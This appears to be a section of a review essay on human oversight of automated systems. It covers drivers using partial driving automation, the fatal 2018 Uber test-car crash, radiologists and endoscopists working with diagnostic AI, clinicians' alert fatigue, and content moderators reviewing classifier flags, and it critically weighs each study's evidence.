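The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US non-profit research organisation, ran these trials with MIT's AgeLab. *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (Reagan, Teoh and colleagues, 2021) studied ten volunteers who each drove a Volvo S90 for four weeks. The car had adaptive cruise control, which manages speed and following distance, and Pilot Assist, which also keeps the car centred in its lane. Drivers chose when to use either one. The researchers counted drivers as disengaged if they were handling a phone or other electronics, or had both hands off the wheel. The longer the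 volunteers used Pilot Assist, the more likely they were to be disengaged. With cruise control alone, they were disengaged about as often as in manual driving, or less often.

Volvo drivers were more than three times as likely to be disengaged after a month of using Pilot Assist as at the beginning, and 17 times as likely to have both hands off the wheel, according to the correction to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020). IIHS had first announced results for 20 drivers of two car models, but then found errors in the coding of the Volvo video. The researchers recoded all the Volvo video and left out the ten Range Rover drivers.

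The figure of 17 probably belongs to a different comparison. Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024), in *Rinse and repeat*, analysed the same ten drivers again. In the last two weeks, the odds of driving hands-free were 17.4 times as high with Pilot Assist as in manual driving. With Pilot Assist, the odds were 9.55 times as high in the last two weeks as in the first two.

Hands-free driving rose from 0.5% of highway driving time with Pilot Assist in the first fortnight to 6.2% in the second. These percentages are based on only 1.6 hours of usable driving in the first fortnight and 1.0 hour in the second, for all ten drivers together, so hands-free time rose from about half a minute to a little under four minutes. This is enough to show that some drivers began to let go of the wheel, but not how much a typical driver changes.

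### Caution that wore off, and a group that never had it

The 2024 study added 19 drivers in the same two cars. Volvo's software changed twice during data collection, so the researchers split the drivers into three groups. Group A was the original ten drivers. Group B drove after an update that kept the automatic steering engaged in more places, and group C drove after a further update that made the hands-on-wheel warnings more insistent. Analysts now also counted eating, grooming and similar activities as distractions. The table shows the share of highway driving time each group spent on activities that occupied their eyes and hands.

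| Group | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Total hours with Pilot Assist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 16.8% | 5.7% | 18.8% | 2.6 |
| B (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 9.6% | 7.4% | 24.7% | 3.0 |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 18.7% | 31.8% | 33.7% | 25.9 |

At first, drivers in groups A and B were less distracted with Pilot Assist than in manual driving. By the second fortnight, group A's overall distraction with Pilot Assist did not differ significantly from its distraction in manual driving, although these drivers manipulated their phones more and let go of the wheel more. Group B's odds of distraction with Pilot Assist had risen to 3.3 times those in manual driving.

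Manual driving serves as a rough control. Group A also became more distracted when driving manually, perhaps because drivers were getting used to the car or the cameras. This familiarity cannot explain the whole change, because their distraction more than tripled with Pilot Assist but rose by only about two-fifths without it.

A change in who was using the system may explain some of the rest. Drivers used automation less in the second fortnight, and Reagan and colleagues suggest that some had tried Pilot Assist cautiously and then stopped using it. The remaining users would then have been the less cautious drivers, which would have raised the average even if no driver's behavior had changed.

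Group C's drivers were distracted for about a third of their time with Pilot Assist from the start. The researchers had recruited this group by highway mileage, and their training stressed the benefits of the automation, where earlier training had stressed its limits. The recruitment, the training or the newer software could explain the difference. These drivers may also have got used to the system too quickly for the study to detect. They averaged two hours each with Pilot Assist in the first fortnight, while group A's drivers averaged 16 minutes in the whole month. Group C's two-week average would have hidden a change within the first hour or so. Studies of AI review could avoid this problem by measuring familiarity by the number of outputs reviewed as well as by weeks of use.

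Not all the evidence shows effort falling. Reagan and colleagues describe work by McDonnell and others, who measured drivers' mental workload before and after six weeks with partial automation. After six weeks, workload was higher with the automation on than in manual driving. It had fallen since the first test drive only on a simple stretch of interstate.

### Learning the timing of attention reminders

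Many cars give disengaged drivers attention reminders, alerts that grow more insistent until the driver reacts. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) examined how 14 people who had never used partial automation responded to these reminders over a month in a 2020 Tesla Model 3.

Tesla's system, Autopilot, relied on a sensor in the steering wheel. When the sensor registered no turning force for a while, the central display flashed a blue light and showed a prompt to turn the wheel slightly. If the driver didn't respond, usually within about 15 seconds, Autopilot added sounds. As a last resort, it slowed the car and locked the driver out of automated steering for the rest of the trip.

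The drivers triggered 3,858 reminders in 12,161 miles with Autopilot on. From week 1 to week 4, reminders that ended at the silent first stage rose by 26%, from 262 to 331 per 1,000 miles. Escalated alerts fell by 64%, from 4.2 to 1.5 per 1,000 miles. The drivers apparently learned how long they could go without touching the wheel before the alerts became unpleasant.

Around the first-stage reminders, the share of time drivers had no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points, and the share they spent looking away from both the road and the display rose by nine. By week 4, drivers also took their hands off the wheel again about a second sooner after an alert ended. A safety manager who tracked only escalated alerts would have seen a large improvement even though drivers were supervising the car less.

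Drivers may have learned this habit from the sensor itself. In week 1, they already had a hand on the wheel when 80% of alerts began, but were not turning it enough for the sensor to register. They could clear these alerts by nudging the wheel, whether or not they were watching the road. By week 4, the share of alerts that began with a hand on the wheel had fallen to 43%. In IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), IIHS president David Harkey argues that if a system trains people to think that "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds", they will do exactly that. Users who clear permission prompts without reading them may have learned a similar habit.

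Mueller and colleagues conclude that reminders change behavior, and the fall in escalated alerts supports this conclusion. This doesn't mean that reminders made the drivers safer. No comparison group drove without reminders or with a different kind, so the study can't show how attentive these drivers would otherwise have been. The researchers coded behavior only from ten seconds before a reminder to ten seconds after it, which leaves out most of each trip. The drivers were also learning to handle an unfamiliar car, and Tesla's fleet went through 12 software versions during the study.

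With only 14 drivers, one person can dominate a result. Lockouts fell from nine in the first week to one in the fourth, but one driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts.

It is also unclear whether many short lapses are safer than a few long ones. IIHS notes that crash risk grows the longer a driver's attention wanders. But if short lapses are frequent enough, the moments of attention between them are of little use.

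### A paid monitor on a familiar route

Volunteers in a borrowed car have no employer checking on them, but Uber employed people to monitor its experimental self-driving cars. On 18 March 2018, one of those cars struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, and the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated.

According to NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the operator had completed the 11.2-mile test route 73 times in autonomous mode. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip that ended in the collision. She looked down towards the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, once for 26.5 seconds.

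Uber's software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her correctly. With 1.2 seconds left, it registered an emergency. It then delayed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do, partly to give the operator time to take over, but it did not alert the operator to the delay. An audible alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator had looked down about six seconds before the crash and looked up again with about one second left. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

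About 19 minutes earlier, the system had warned the operator that it was disengaging, and she had taken control within three seconds. But a monitor who waits for a warning protects only against failures that the system detects in time.

Uber's system also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted collision warning and automatic braking, which the two companies considered incompatible with it. Volvo later simulated the crash with its own braking switched on, assuming ideal sensors. The car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations and slowed to under 10 mph in the other three.

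Uber had cut the number of operators in its test cars from two to one. An inward-facing camera recorded the operator. Uber said managers spot-checked the footage, but it could not document how often. The operator had no reprimands on file and had received a performance reward for the last quarter of 2017.

The Board found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone distracted her. It called her prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency" and ruled out fatigue. It concluded that Uber had not adequately recognised the risk of complacency or developed effective countermeasures. It judged that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

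The word "complacency" is easier to justify here than in most studies of reviewers. Uber was testing an unfinished system that it expected to fail at times, so watching a television show could not have been part of a sensible plan for dividing attention. Experience on the route could not have justified so little monitoring either, because even 73 runs without any failure would have been compatible with a failure rate of about 4% per run. But the NTSB's figures on where the operator looked come from the final trip, so they cannot show whether her monitoring had declined over the earlier ones.

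### Watching the driver's eyes

After the crash, Uber brought back the second operator and began monitoring operators' attentiveness in real time. The Board said these changes begin to address the problem. The IIHS researchers also favour monitoring that tracks a driver's head or eyes. Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025) argue in *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, the published version of the Volvo study, that group C's high distraction from the beginning strengthens the case for such monitoring.

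Unlike a steering sensor, a camera could detect a driver who looks at a phone while resting a hand on the wheel. The Volvo and Tesla trials show the weaknesses of steering sensors, but they do not show that cameras work better, because both systems relied on steering sensors. Tesla did not use the Model 3's driver-facing camera to monitor attention during Autopilot use at the time.

Drivers might learn a camera's limits as quickly as they learned the steering sensor's, and glance up just often enough to prevent an alert. Video also does not always show where a driver is looking. In Mueller and colleagues' footage, trained analysts could not code drivers' gaze around 1,229 of the 3,786 first-stage reminders, partly because of darkness and sunglasses. Purpose-built eye trackers would presumably do better.

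An alert can draw a driver's eyes off the road. Before a first-stage reminder, the Tesla drivers spent 77% of their time looking at the road. While the reminder was showing, this fell to 56%, and the time spent looking at the display rose from 12% to 32%. A camera-based system that put its warnings on the same display could have the same effect.

A driver who is watching the road may still fail to notice a hazard, realise that the car will not deal with it, or take over in time. Mueller and colleagues point out that no technology on the market can detect what a driver is thinking. Reagan and colleagues cite an experiment by Schwarz and others in which drivers using partial automation turned to other activities and then did not recover from an unexpected failure, although the researchers had told them to watch for one. A fair test of cameras would include such failures. Researchers could randomly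 assign drivers to camera or steering-wheel monitoring for several weeks, then expose both groups to an unannounced failure in a simulator or on a closed track.

Steering design may also affect drivers' readiness to take over. Some systems switch off when the driver turns the wheel, while others let the driver steer along with them. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) reports that drivers used to systems that switch off were less willing to steer or put their hands on the wheel in risky situations than drivers used to shared steering. The two groups drove different vehicles and may differ in other ways. If the steering design is responsible, a driver could pass an eye-tracking camera's attention check and still hesitate to take the wheel.

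## Doctors checking diagnostic AI

The driving trials recorded where people looked, but not how many failures they caught. Researchers who study diagnostic AI can count the errors doctors catch by showing them cases with known diagnoses alongside wrong suggestions from the software. These doctors decide whether to accept the software's answer, whereas the mammogram readers described earlier searched the images without AI.

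Doctors' checking of diagnostic AI can fail in three ways. A doctor may follow wrong advice, even on the first day with a new system. A doctor may not notice when a system that used to work well gets worse. And a doctor may lose the skill to make the diagnosis unaided. Only the loss of skill is by definition a change in the doctor, and the evidence for it is the most disputed.

### Following wrong advice

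In an early experiment on wrong advice, *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category from a simulated AI system, which the researchers presented as real. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

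When the AI's suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience chose the right category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists were right 19.8% of the time, moderately experienced ones 24.8% and very experienced ones 45.5%. These figures slightly understate how often radiologists rejected a wrong suggestion, because those who rejected it but chose another wrong category were also counted as mistaken.

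A tool in clinical use should be wrong much less often than 12 times in 40. The radiologists in the experiment had many chances to discover that the suggestions were unreliable. Doctors who rarely see an error have fewer chances, so they may catch a smaller share of errors. Because of its high error rate, the experiment also cannot show how much harm automation bias does in a hospital. That harm depends on how often the AI is wrong and how well the same doctors would do without it. The accuracy figures compare readings with right and wrong suggestions, not readings with and without AI.

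AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an experiment by Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham. Ten readers interpreted a test set of 60 mammography cases unaided and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. The set included 14 cancers that the tool had failed to mark. For those cancers, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% unaided and 39% with the tool. Eye tracking showed that, with the tool, they also looked at slightly fewer points per second in these cases and spent slightly less time on each point.

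Deference alone does not explain the results. On healthy women's mammograms that the tool wrongly flagged, specificity (the share of healthy women correctly cleared) rose from 21% to 39% when readers used the tool, whereas deference would have lowered it. Readers may have become more reluctant to recall anyone once they had the tool, which would account for both changes. Or they may have judged the marked areas more carefully and neglected the rest of the image. Practice could also have played a part, because everyone read without the tool first.

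Experience may help doctors avoid being misled by an AI tool's false alarms. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, had nine radiologists read 20 brain scans with and without a commercial tool that looks for aneurysms, weak bulges in an artery. The tool gave a false alarm on half the scans. Without the tool, the three least experienced readers were certain that no aneurysm was present in 19 of 30 readings of the falsely marked spots. With it, they were certain in only 7 of 30. The three most experienced readers were certain in 19 of 30 either way. The result for experienced readers comes from only three people, and Kim and colleagues tested false alarms rather than missed aneurysms.

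Two of the radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up an AI finding for legal reasons, even if they doubted it. Automation bias may therefore be partly due to concern about liability. Paying closer attention to the scan would not help a doctor who already thinks the AI is wrong.

A tool can mislead doctors in this way and still be worth having. The least experienced readers in Kim and colleagues' study found 69% of the aneurysms on their own and all of them with the tool. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes a Swedish trial of breast screening with more than 100,000 women. Readers with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading, and the reading workload fell by 44%. The review also describes a trial in which wrong advice misled physicians trained in AI literacy,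 so explaining the risk to doctors does not remove it.

### Failing to notice that a system has deteriorated

A diagnostic system can get worse after a hospital installs it, for instance because of a technical fault or a change in the patient population. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether physicians would notice. Their 48 participants, 18 of whom were final-year medical students, classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI system. They were told that the system had been 96% accurate in validation.

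The recordings came in four blocks of ten, each with five normal and five abnormal sounds. The researchers set the AI to answer correctly nine times in the first block, six in the second, five in the third and never in the last. In the last block they also paired each sound with a visual display from a different recording, as a further clue that something had gone wrong.

Participants' average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The AI was wrong about every recording in the last block, and there were only two possible answers, so participants caught 58% of its errors in that block. Half the participants gave an unaided answer before they saw the AI's. The accuracy of those first answers did not decline significantly across the blocks, so tiredness or harder recordings cannot explain much of the fall.

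Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants said without prompting that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 said it had got worse.

The early decline was hard to spot. A physician who is right 80% of the time unaided, and whose mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, would on average disagree with the AI about two or three of the ten recordings in the first block, four or five in the second, five in the third and eight in the last. The change between the first two blocks could easily be chance. Eight disagreements out of ten are much harder to dismiss, but the physician could not tell from a disagreement alone which of the two was wrong.

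Among participants who answered first, confidence in their own judgement had fallen significantly by the third block, but trust in the AI did not fall significantly until the fourth. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the 96% figure led physicians to doubt themselves before they doubted the system.

The experiment fitted a decline that might take months in a hospital into one sitting. Hospital doctors would see many more cases, but they would also have other work and a long record of good performance to reassure them. A real fault might also be subtler or intermittent. The experiment is good evidence that physicians can overlook a severe malfunction, but weaker evidence about how long they would overlook one at work.

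In the first block, the physicians scored below the 90% that the AI achieved alone, so their corrections did more harm than good. In the later blocks, they were a safeguard compared with the failing AI alone, but they did worse than physicians judging unaided. Sánchez describes a trial of written cases in which physicians also scored below a good system working alone. Physicians with access to GPT-4, an OpenAI language model from 2023, scored 76%, compared with 74% for those without it and 92% for the model alone.

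### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

One proposed remedy is to make doctors commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's answer, so that it cannot shape their first impression. Researchers call this a form of cognitive forcing. Schlicker and colleagues expected this method to help physicians override wrong advice, and randomly assigned half of their participants to judge first.

Judging before seeing the AI's answer did not help. In the last block, participants who judged first were 52% accurate, against 65% for those who saw the AI's answer from the start. With 24 people in each group, the margin of error on that difference is about 14 percentage points, so the result does not show that judging first does harm, but it also doesn't support the idea that judging first protects patients from a failing system.

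Judging first led participants to form independent opinions, but the remedy failed when they gave up those opinions to agree with the AI. In the last block, every time a participant changed their first answer to match the AI, they replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

A hospital could still record those first answers and compare them with the AI's across many doctors, which would reveal a jump in disagreements long before any one doctor could be sure of it. Schlicker and colleagues likewise argue that hospitals and developers are better placed than a busy physician to detect malfunctions, because they can track changes over many patients. They add that an independent assessment may help doctors keep their diagnostic skills but takes more time per case.

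### Unaided detection in Polish colonoscopy centres

The most widely discussed evidence that AI erodes doctors' skills comes from colonoscopy, in which an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera. AI software can mark suspected polyps on the live video. The usual measure of an endoscopist's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma, a type of polyp that can develop into cancer. Patients of endoscopists with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

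*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021 for a randomised trial. The centres then used it on some dates and switched it off on others. The study compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before AI was introduced with 648 from the three months after, all performed without AI. Each of the 19 endoscopists had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

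The unaided detection rate fell by six percentage points, from 28.4% to 22.4% (95% confidence interval for the difference, 1.6 to 10.5 points). The odds of finding an adenoma fell by 31% after adjusting for the patients' age and sex.

The centres' work changed in other ways at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity for patients on their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study, with and without AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Busier endoscopists may have withdrawn the camera faster, but the study had no data on withdrawal times. The waiting-list patients may also have differed in ways that age and sex don't reflect, and the researchers did not know why doctors had referred 37% of the patients.

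The examinations done with AI make the result harder to interpret. Their detection rate was 25.3%, lower than the 28.4% achieved without AI before the software was introduced, though the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. Budzyń and colleagues cite a trial in which the same software raised detection by about a fifth, which would have taken 28.4% to roughly 34%. The endoscopists may have got worse, with the software only partly making up for it, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, which would have lowered detection both with and without AI. The study can't rule out either explanation.

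The decline was also uneven. The rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female endoscopists. Among the 14 male endoscopists it fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, which is small enough to be chance. The centres with the highest rates at the start had the largest falls. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high figures to be followed by more ordinary ones. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change.

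Even if AI caused the fall, "deskilling" may be the wrong word for it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that endoscopists who come to rely on AI may become less motivated, focused and responsible when working without it. That would be a loss of effort rather than skill, and it could recover quickly. They also argue that the skills of such experienced endoscopists were unlikely to change much in a few months for reasons unrelated to AI. The same argument makes it less likely that AI eroded their skills in that time.

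### Replies and later colonoscopy studies

The journal published several responses in December 2025. In a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) proposed that endoscopists had reallocated their skills rather than simply lost them. When software helps detect polyps, a doctor might spend less effort scanning each frame and more on exposing hidden parts of the bowel wall. They considered this harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. They recommended measuring performance separately with and without AI, and scheduling regular practice with it switched off.

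In the same correspondence, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov pointed to an experiment by Troya and colleagues, in which endoscopists' eyes travelled a shorter distance when AI helped them. Levartovsky and Kopylov took this to mean that endoscopists wait for the software's markings instead of searching systematically. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Yuichi Mori replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses, and that the field needs trials to find out whether the effect is real.

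Mori also took part in a prospective follow-up in Norway, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026). The researchers followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They counted the colonoscopies that found a polyp of at least 5 mm, a measure that does not depend on biopsy results.

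| Study and endoscopists | Unaided examinations compared | Detection before AI | Detection afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues, 19 experienced | Before AI arrived, and on AI-free days in the following months | 28.4% (adenomas) | 22.4% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, 6 experienced | Before AI arrived, and after its removal | 28.3% (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 27.2% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, 7 inexperienced | Before AI arrived, and after its removal | 31.9% (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 36.3% |

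Detection did not change significantly in either Norwegian group. For the experienced endoscopists, the odds of detection afterwards were 0.93 times the original odds, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. That makes a lasting fall as large as the Polish estimate unlikely, though a smaller one is possible. The inexperienced endoscopists were still learning during the study, which could have hidden some loss of skill, and three of them performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The study also counted only polyps of 5 mm or more, so it would have missed a decline in finding smaller ones.

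Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. They suggest that the decline might disappear once endoscopists stop using AI.

A Japanese study casts doubt on that explanation. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, installed AI in half of one hospital's endoscopy rooms and tracked detection for three years. *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), Okumura's response to critics, confirms that endoscopists examined patients both with and without AI throughout. They were in much the same position as the Polish endoscopists for far longer, but their unaided detection did not decline. Those who were good at finding adenomas at the start continued to improve.

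The Japanese study has its own weaknesses. Endoscopists could have improved over the three years for reasons unrelated to AI, offsetting any decline. The researchers also matched patients statistically instead of assigning them at random, and the matching may have been imperfect. Endoscopists found 31 invasive cancers in the group without AI and 16 in the group with it, a gap that Okumura's team attributes mainly to unmeasured differences between the patients.

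Bainbridge's worry that operators might never acquire the skill also applies to doctors who learn with AI from the start. The little evidence available is encouraging. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) compared endoscopists who had trained with AI to others who had trained without it, and found that training with AI improved the quality of later independent work. But the study covered only six endoscopists, so differences in individual talent could account for the result.

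The colonoscopy studies do not establish that AI makes endoscopists worse at working without it. A convincing test would randomly assign endoscopists to work with or without AI for a long period and measure everyone's unaided detection on similar patients at the start and end.

### Hospital alerts that doctors stop answering

Familiarity can also lead doctors to ignore a computer. Hospital record systems check doctors' decisions and raise alerts when, for example, a doctor prescribes two drugs that interact. A doctor who has stopped reading the alerts will usually dismiss them.

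In *Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts*, Embi and Leonard (2012) measured for 36 weeks how doctors responded to alerts prompting them to consider a patient for a clinical trial. According to Fierce Healthcare's *EHR alerts help recruit patients for clinical trials*, doctors responded to about half the alerts at first, and the response rate then fell by 2.7% every two weeks. At the end it was still between 30% and 40%. Habituation would likely cause a gradual decline like this, although doctors might also have learned which patients were unsuitable.

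A larger study did not find the same pattern. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) analysed more than 1.2 million care reminders and 326,000 drug alerts sent to 112 clinicians in and around New York City. To test for habituation, the researchers followed six new reminders from the month each was introduced, and found that acceptance did not decline over time.

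The likelihood that a clinician accepted a given reminder fell by 30% for each additional reminder per visit. It also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. These figures compare clinicians with one another, so they do not prove that sending a clinician fewer reminders would make that clinician more likely to accept them.

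Clinicians may already have been habituated to reminders in general, even though their acceptance of new reminders didn't decline. The typical clinician in the study received more than 4,000 reminders a year and accepted about a fifth of them. Someone used to clicking past reminders may treat a new one like an old one from the first day, so acceptance would have no early peak to fall from. It could be even harder to detect habituation to drug alerts, because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them.

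Dismissing alerts can be sensible. In *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts*, 55% of the physicians surveyed admitted to dismissing alerts without reading them. When the researchers removed about 13,000 non-critical alerts a month, prescribing did not change significantly, which suggests that those alerts had little effect on it. But a doctor who dismisses alerts unread risks missing the occasional one that matters.

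### Editing AI-drafted notes and messages

AI systems also draft clinic notes and replies to patients, which a doctor should correct before signing or sending. The studies of scans, heart sounds and alerts don't show whether doctors edit these drafts less as they grow used to them, and they offer only limited guidance because checking a draft is a different task. A radiologist can look at the scan again, but a doctor checking a note for something the AI left out may have only their memory of the visit to check it against.

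Hospitals could easily track editing by comparing each draft with the final version. A fall in editing, like a rising approval rate, would not by itself show that review had got worse, because doctors might have learned to give the software better instructions, or stopped editing for style while still correcting factual errors. A rise in the share of drafts that doctors sign within seconds would be more worrying, particularly for long notes.

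Researchers could measure how many errors doctors catch by planting some in the AI's drafts, such as a wrong dose or an omitted allergy. Doing this in real records would endanger patients unless the system blocked every uncorrected draft before it reached the record or the patient. A safer test would give doctors simulated visits and drafts when they start using the software and again some months later. But doctors who know they are being tested may read more carefully than they do at the end of a clinic, so even a steady result would not prove that they are as careful at work.

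## Content moderators working with automated flags

Content moderators decide whether posts break a platform's rules, and software often picks the posts they review. Researchers have seen moderators follow automated cues without judging the post, but the cause seems to be pressure to meet targets. Nobody has shown that moderators do this more as they get used to a tool.

### From automated flag to appeal

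Platforms first write rules, train moderators and train classifiers, programs that estimate whether a post breaks a rule. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, describes these as preparatory steps. Review then typically goes through five stages:

1. A classifier scores a post, and software removes it, leaves it up or flags it for a person to review. Users can also report posts.
2. The flagged post joins a queue, sometimes with the suspicious words highlighted.
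3. A moderator decides what to do with the post, while working to targets for speed and accuracy.
4. A quality checker looks again at a sample of the moderator's decisions.
5. If a user complains, the platform reviews the decision.

For content moderators, a faulty output is a flag on a post that breaks no rule, and the catch rate is the share of these wrong flags that they reject. Moderators have little chance to catch harmful posts that the classifier misses, because they don't see a post unless it is flagged or reported.

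Wrong flags can be common. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) examined the 0.5% of tweets that a classifier scored as most hateful. On average across languages, 38% of these were offensive but not hate speech, so a moderator who accepted every flag at that level would wrongly remove more than a third of the posts as hate speech. Moderators in such a queue see errors often, so rarity should be less of a reason for them to miss errors than it is for baggage screeners.

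At several stages of moderation, a reviewer can accept an automated flag without examining the post. A moderator can delete the highlighted words without reading the sentence around them. A quality checker who sees those highlights can do the same, and a person handling a complaint can simply confirm the earlier decision.

It can also be hard to say which flags are wrong, so any catch rate for moderators depends on whose verdict counts as correct. *Platforms on the hook?* (Vargas Penagos, 2025) describes a video of a Pakistani politician's speech that Meta's systems flagged 45 times as possible incitement to violence. Two human reviewers then reached opposite conclusions. Meta's policy experts decided that the video broke no rule, and the company's Oversight Board agreed.

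### Nineteen seconds per item

Chatterjee, Gupta and Thomas (2025) interviewed 16 commercial moderators in India for *To let content be or not be*. The moderators routinely had about 1,500 items to review in an eight-hour shift, according to the University of Queensland's *Judgement call* (2025). That leaves about 19 seconds per item, or about 17 if they take an hour of breaks.

Other moderators report even less time. IHRB's *Content moderation is a new factory floor of exploitation* quotes one who handled 700 to 1,000 cases a shift at 7 to 12 seconds each. Even 1,000 cases at 12 seconds each would take only three hours and 20 minutes, less than a full day. The moderator may have had other duties, or the time limit may have covered only part of the work on each case.

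Speed alone does not prove that moderators are rubber-stamping flags. A moderator can read a short comment in a few seconds, and a low average review time can include long, careful reviews of hard cases. In an eight-hour shift, someone who spends ten seconds on each of 1,300 easy items has 79 seconds for each of another 200. Airport screeners who handled more than five images a minute detected most threats. A decision made in less time than it takes to read or watch the post would be stronger evidence of rubber-stamping.

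*Hard labour conditions of online moderators* (Chatterjee, Gupta and Thomas, 2025) provides more direct evidence, gathered by watching moderators' work through screen-sharing. It describes one moderator who removed flagged words without considering the context. She was following her supervisor's instruction to make sure that "none of the highlighted yellow words remained on the profile", so her rubber-stamping was not complacency.

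Another moderator skipped posts flagged for de-ranking, which makes a post less visible. De-ranking took four steps, while removing a post took two. Moderators with targets to meet have reason to take such shortcuts from their first week. The study does report one change with experience: moderators reduced long guidelines to a short list of "dos and don'ts". That could make them faster without making them less accurate, or lead them to overlook violations not on the list. Interviews with 16 people cannot show which is more common.

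These moderators also had to be at least 95% accurate, but a target like this does not always catch a moderator who accepts flags without checking them. If 5% of flags are wrong, a moderator who accepts all of them is still 95% accurate. If 40% are wrong, the same moderator is only 60% accurate, but a quality checker who also trusts the highlights will miss many of the mistakes.

### Agreement with algorithmic suggestions

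Some of the best evidence that flags influence people comes from Wikipedia, where volunteers review each other's edits. TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker studied a tool that flags an edit when a model's estimate of damage crosses a set threshold (*Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness*, 2020). Across 23 language editions, people undid edits just above a threshold more often than edits just below it. Since the two groups are about equally suspicious, the difference is probably due to the flag.

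Moderators may have deferred to the model, or the flags may have drawn their attention to damage they would have missed. Other users were less likely to reverse the moderators' decisions when the edit had been flagged, which suggests that the flags pointed to real damage, but the flags could have swayed those users too. The study did not test whether the flags' effect changed as people got used to the tool.

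On Reddit, volunteers often overrule automated moderators. Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026), in *The Gray Area*, analysed 4.3 million moderation actions from 24 communities over five years. About one in seven actions belonged to a disputed case, in which different moderators took opposite actions. In 87% of disputed cases, a bot acted first and a human last, and most of these were bot removals that a human then reversed. One bot removed a joke about body fat because its author used the word "europoor", which was on a list of racist terms.

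These figures cannot show how often volunteers agree with the bots, because the log may not record when a moderator reviews a bot's removal and upholds it. Many of the bots used simple keyword filters, which make more obvious mistakes than a modern language model would.

Alipour and colleagues also found that when one human moderator reversed another, the one who made the reversal had been a moderator for 51 days longer on average. This compares different people, and senior moderators may have more authority to overrule others. It does not show whether anyone became more or less willing to challenge a bot over time.

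Some professional moderators say they ignore their AI tools. *AI is replacing online moderators, but it's bad at the job* (The Star, 2025) reports Bloomberg interviews in which 12 of 13 moderators said the tools made their work harder. One in Kazakhstan said the AI's suggestions were wrong about 80% of the time, adding, "We don't even look at them." A TikTok moderator who had used an AI system for more than a year was still correcting its labels. Many of the moderators feared that AI would replace them, which may have influenced their accounts. It is reasonable to ignore a tool that is usually wrong, but moderators who do so will not notice if it improves.

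*Power Echoes* (Li, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested suggestions with 50 users of online platforms, not professional moderators. Each judged 70 disputes between customers and businesses, and half the participants saw suggestions that the researchers had written but presented as AI output. The suggestions reduced most of the participants' biases towards businesses. But participants who saw them were more inclined to believe whichever side included a web link, even though the links led nowhere. One said the AI's "verification" made such citations seem more trustworthy. All the suggestions matched the majority verdict of earlier reviewers, so the experiment did not test whether people would reject bad advice.

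### AI, professional and user judgments of the same comments

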